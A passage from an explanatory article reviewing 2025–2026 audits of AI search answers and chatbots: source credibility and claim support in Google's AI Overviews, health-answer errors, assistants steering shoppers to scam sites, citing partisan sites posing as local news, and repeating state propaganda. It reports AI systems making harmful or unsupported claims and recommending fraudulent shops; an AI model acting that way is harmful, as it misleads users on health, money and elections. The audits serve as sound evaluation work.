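| Average score of cited sites | 0.732 | 0.737 | 0.751 | 0.737 |
| Average score of first-page results | 0.611 | 0.645 | 0.624 | 0.636 |
| Citations to social media and video platforms | 14.2% | 10.7% | 13.4% | 13.9% |
| First-page links to those platforms | 49.9% | 26.7% | 49.4% | 39.0% |
| Claims with support | 89.0% | 94.8% | 91.4% | 93.7% |

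The cited sites were more credible on average than the first-page results in all 19 categories, though the difference was not statistically significant in three small ones. But these first pages averaged about 32 links each, half of them to platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, and few people read that far. The comparison changes when it includes only the top results:

| Results compared | Average score of results | Average score of sites the Overview cited |
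|---|---|---|
| First | 0.777 | 0.740 |
| First three | 0.753 | 0.736 |
| First five | 0.740 | 0.734 |
| First ten | 0.696 | 0.730 |
| Whole page | 0.618 | 0.728 |

Someone who usually opens the top result would therefore get a slightly more credible source than the average one behind an Overview. The Overviews' advantage over the whole first page also depends on which sites have ratings. When Xu and colleagues kept only sites that a second set of ratings also covered, the gap shrank from 0.110 to 0.008. The remaining sites had much higher average scores, which suggests that most of the original gap came from low-scoring sites on the first page, including social media.

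On average, nearly 30% of the sites an Overview cited did not appear on the first page. These sites scored higher (0.757) than the cited sites that did appear there (0.724), so Google does not seem to have been using worse sources. Google says it may run several related searches for one query when producing an Overview, which could bring in good pages that the original search ranked lower.

Of the 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support. The cited pages didn't mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with each other on 1.4%. Readers who see only the summary can't detect a contradiction. People who rechecked 100 of Grok's verdicts agreed with 98, and both errors favored the Overview.

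The true rate could still be lower than 11.0%, because the researchers did not read posts or videos on social platforms. If those posts and videos supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Late page downloads also made some Overviews look worse than they were. Only 48% of claims in the Climate category had support, largely because weather pages had changed before the researchers saved them.

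Xu and colleagues describe source quality and support as "largely independent" in their abstract, but they report no direct test of this, and the two appear related in their category averages. The five categories with the highest support (health, politics, science, business and finance, and hobbies) were all among the six with the most credible sources. Technology, shopping, and jobs and education were low on both measures. Topics differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that better sources lead to better support. Comparing individual Overviews on the same topic would be a fairer test.

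The audit did not measure whether the supported claims were correct.

### Health questions in September 2026

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) measured all three on the same answers. From September 16 to 18, 2026, they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with physicians' grading criteria. Google returned an Overview for 96.4% of them.

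To assess source quality, they compared the pages each Overview cited with the top five ordinary results. Their program checked for features such as a qualified author, references and a visible date. The cited pages scored lower on four of six criteria, but all the differences were small. Pages score well on these criteria if they show who wrote them and when, which is useful but doesn't establish that they are right. The HSE's outdated page would pass the date check because it shows a review date.

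Leading medical sites also made up a smaller share of the Overviews' citations than of the top-five results. The Cleveland Clinic supplied 8.0% of the results but 4.7% of the citations, and the NHS 3.1% and 1.5%. WebMD, a commercial publisher, had a larger share of the citations (2.0%) than of the results (1.4%). However, the Overviews cited the Cleveland Clinic almost as many times as it appeared in the top five (1,119 against 1,158). Its share was lower mostly because Overviews cite more pages, so they seem to have added weaker sources alongside the clinic more than they replaced it.

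For support, Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, a model that compares a statement with a source. It found support for 47.1% of the cited statements it could check. It was stricter than people, who rechecked 100 statements. HallOumi accepted 76.1% of those that people considered supported, a figure known as its sensitivity, and rejected 90.9% of those that people considered unsupported, its specificity. These figures make it possible to correct the result:

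corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 56.7%

Because people checked only 100 statements, the true rate could plausibly be between 45% and 69%. In one answer, Google told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the pages cited for that advice recommended it. A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

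GPT-4.1 graded the Overviews' correctness against the physicians' criteria, and they earned 38.2% of the available points. Most of the points they lost for accuracy were for omissions rather than false statements, partly because the physicians wrote the criteria for chatbot answers, which tend to be longer. The errors are more worrying than the omissions. For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews for those questions made one. On 413 questions about possible emergencies, 94.9% of the Overviews recommended care with the right urgency, and about 21 did not.

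Support had no measurable relationship with the combined score for accuracy and completeness. Overviews without citations scored 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for those with citations. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may answer largely from memory, or may write an answer first and then look for matching pages. They can't tell which is right without comparing the same model with and without search. Source quality also mattered very little, with a weak positive relationship to the score under one set of criteria and a weak negative one under the other.

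High-risk questions were the most likely to get an Overview that cited no sources (17.6%, compared with 6.4% of low-risk questions). Some of these Overviews may have cited only videos, because the researchers excluded video links. The pattern was also much weaker for short questions, so it may reflect question length more than risk.

Neither audit team examined the content of cited videos, so a cardiologist's lecture and a supplement seller's advertisement would look the same in their results. In the spring study, Overviews cited YouTube more than any other site, with 5.5% of citations, ahead of Wikipedia with 4.4%.

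### Why the two audits disagree about support

In spring, 94.8% of health claims had support, and the corrected figure for September was 56.7%. The product may have changed in between, but the methods differed too much for the figures to show a decline.

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Trending searches that produced 74 Overviews | HealthBench questions averaging 44 words, which produced 3,481 |
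| What they checked | Single facts | Whole paragraphs or bullet points |
| Where they looked for support | Every page the Overview cited | Only pages cited for that passage |
| Checker | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi, with a correction |

Where an audit looks for support probably matters a lot. Suppose an Overview cites the NHS beside its advice on chest pain, but the advice came from the American Heart Association's page, which it cites further down. Xu and colleagues would count the claim as supported, while Agnoli and colleagues would not. The stricter rule better reflects what a reader finds after clicking the link beside a sentence, but the looser one is better at detecting claims that Google's model made up.

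*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), an earlier audit by Wu and colleagues, also found weak support. Its tool, SourceCheckup, uses a language model to compare medical statements with their cited sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements were still unsupported. Those models are now more than two years old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

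### Money and shopping

In the spring audit, Google's answers on business and finance used credible sources and had support for 91.4% of their claims. But the queries were trending searches, and the audit didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so we can't infer much from it about whether Google gives sound advice on choosing a pension or paying off a debt.

*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a November 2026 study in which the company Podqi tested whether assistants send shoppers to fraudulent or misleading sites. For 151 brands, Podqi asked questions such as where to buy the brand's products or what its regional websites were. Perplexity showed risky sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Some sites impersonated real retailers, some posed as retailers that had closed, and others sold knockoffs.

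In the study, 57% of the answers that showed one of these sites recommended shopping there, 34% made no comment on the site and 9% warned the shopper about it. An audit that only counted links would treat the warnings as failures. Answers to questions about smaller brands were more likely to include risky sites, possibly because reliable information about those brands is scarcer online.

Checking whether a shop is genuine is much easier than checking financial advice. For a question about pensions, an auditor would need criteria written by financial experts, like those physicians wrote for HealthBench, and would have to consider the user's age, income and country.

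### Elections and sites that pose as local news

Several audits before the US midterm elections of November 2026 looked at "pink slime" sites, which present partisan material as local news. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes NewsGuard analysts, who described one of these audits in Politico. The analysts asked seven assistants about candidates and issues that 12 such sites had recently covered. The assistants cited at least one of the sites in 48.2% of 168 responses, and only one response mentioned that the source was partisan. ChatGPT cited the sites most often, in 70.8% of its responses, and Grok least often, in 29.2%.

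The 48.2% applies to questions the analysts built from the sites' own coverage, so a partisan site was certain to have something relevant. It is not the rate for election questions in general. The sample was also too small to rank most of the assistants. Each assistant gave 24 responses. ChatGPT's rate represents 17 of them and Grok's seven, which is a clear difference, but Copilot, at 54.2%, and Claude, at 50%, differed by a single response.

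*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes a similar test by NPR in October. When asked which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon calls its articles news, but all 16 are about McCann. It belongs to a group of 37 sites, ten of which each promote one Democrat in a close race. NPR could not find out who ran them. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those in the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Google's products did not promote the sites.

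A rater following Google's manual would probably have caught the Beacon, since nobody could say who was responsible for it and its articles served one candidate. A list of site ratings might have missed it, because a new site with 16 articles may have no rating. Claims about McCann could be accurate and fully supported and still harm voters, who would be reading campaign material without knowing it. Only a measure of source quality would reveal that harm.

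Other audits grade the answers as well as the sources. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". The second figure is less useful because it combines three different faults.

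Broadcasters found similar problems in the previous generation of assistants. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters grade answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing problems in 31%. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a March 2025 audit of eight AI search engines, also found that they cited news poorly.

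### Networks that publish false claims in bulk

In early 2025, chatbots repeated claims from Pravda, a Kremlin-linked network, in a third of NewsGuard's tests. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Seven of the ten chatbots tested cited its articles directly, according to The Daily Declaration's *Sobering Study Uncovers Russian Propaganda in AI Chatbots* (2025).

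Web search may have made assistants more likely to repeat false claims. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims on controversial news topics in 35% of NewsGuard's tests in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to 0%. NewsGuard considers this drop a key factor, but it explains only part of the increase, because the rate among questions the chatbots did answer also rose, from about 26% to 35%.

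More recent results are mixed. In an August 2026 test with NewsGuard, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that popular chatbots mostly disputed false stories from foreign states. AI summaries in search engines did worse but still disputed them most of the time. But the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American research institute, reported in March that "state-aligned propaganda appeared in 57 percent of responses" about global conflicts (quoted in AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda*, 2026).

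These results may be compatible, because citing a state's media is different from repeating its false claims. A chatbot might cite a Russian outlet to show what the Russian government says, or to rebut it. An auditor should therefore record whether the answer endorses, attributes or rejects the outlet's claim.

Assistants can also cite small networks of sites, especially on narrow questions. NewsGuard asked in Mandarin how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition to impeach the president. DeepSeek cited Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, for the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Copilot cited AmigoNews.net for a false figure of 8 million. That site belongs to a network of 13 fake news sites reportedly controlled by the Chinese government.

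Publishing a correction may not be enough to fix such answers. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims and fake content in August. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after the charity published its fact checks. A data void can't explain the later errors, because by then the assistants could have found the fact checks.

### How audits can mislead

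Trending searches are real queries, but they don't represent what people usually ask. Half of the queries in the spring audit were about sports, and only 0.5% were about health. Rare diseases and personal financial problems rarely trend. HealthBench has the opposite weakness because its questions are long and demanding. When Agnoli and colleagues looked only at single questions of 44 words or fewer, the main results held, but the share of Overviews without sources fell from 9.4% to 5.8%.

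Many of the sources in an audit have no site rating. In the spring audit, ratings covered 60% of Overview citations and 49% of first-page links. If the unrated sites had averaged 0.5 among the citations and 0.7 on the first page, the first page would have been slightly more credible overall. That seems unlikely, since many of the unrated links led to social platforms, but the ratings can't rule it out. The ratings were also for news sites, so a high score is weak evidence of a publisher's knowledge of cardiology.

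Answers also vary between runs. Xu and colleagues found that when the same search produced an Overview on different days, the set of links was identical only 0.24% of the time. On average, two Overviews shared 15.7% of all the different links they cited between them, which is about two shared links if each Overview has eight. One screenshot of a good or bad answer is therefore weak evidence of what other people see.

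Averages over thousands of answers are much steadier. Giving each distinct search equal weight changed the overall support rate by only 0.14 percentage points. But an auditor who wants to know whether a particular question ever produces a dangerous source has to ask that question repeatedly. If a supplement shop appears in 20% of answers about chest pain, and runs are independent, the chance of missing it is 80% with one run, 33% with five and 11% with ten.

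The language of a question can matter as much as the choice of product. The French newspaper Les Echos found that Mistral's assistant repeated false information about France and its president 58% of the time in English but 31% in French, according to Euronews (2025). Both 2026 audits of AI Overviews used English and US settings, so they do not show how Google answers questions in Icelandic.

Products can change soon after a test, sometimes because of it. Google removed the liver test summaries, which fixed those searches, but someone with the same worry might phrase the question differently. An auditor who repeats a study should therefore reuse some old questions, to see whether the answers have improved, and add new wordings that the company has not seen.
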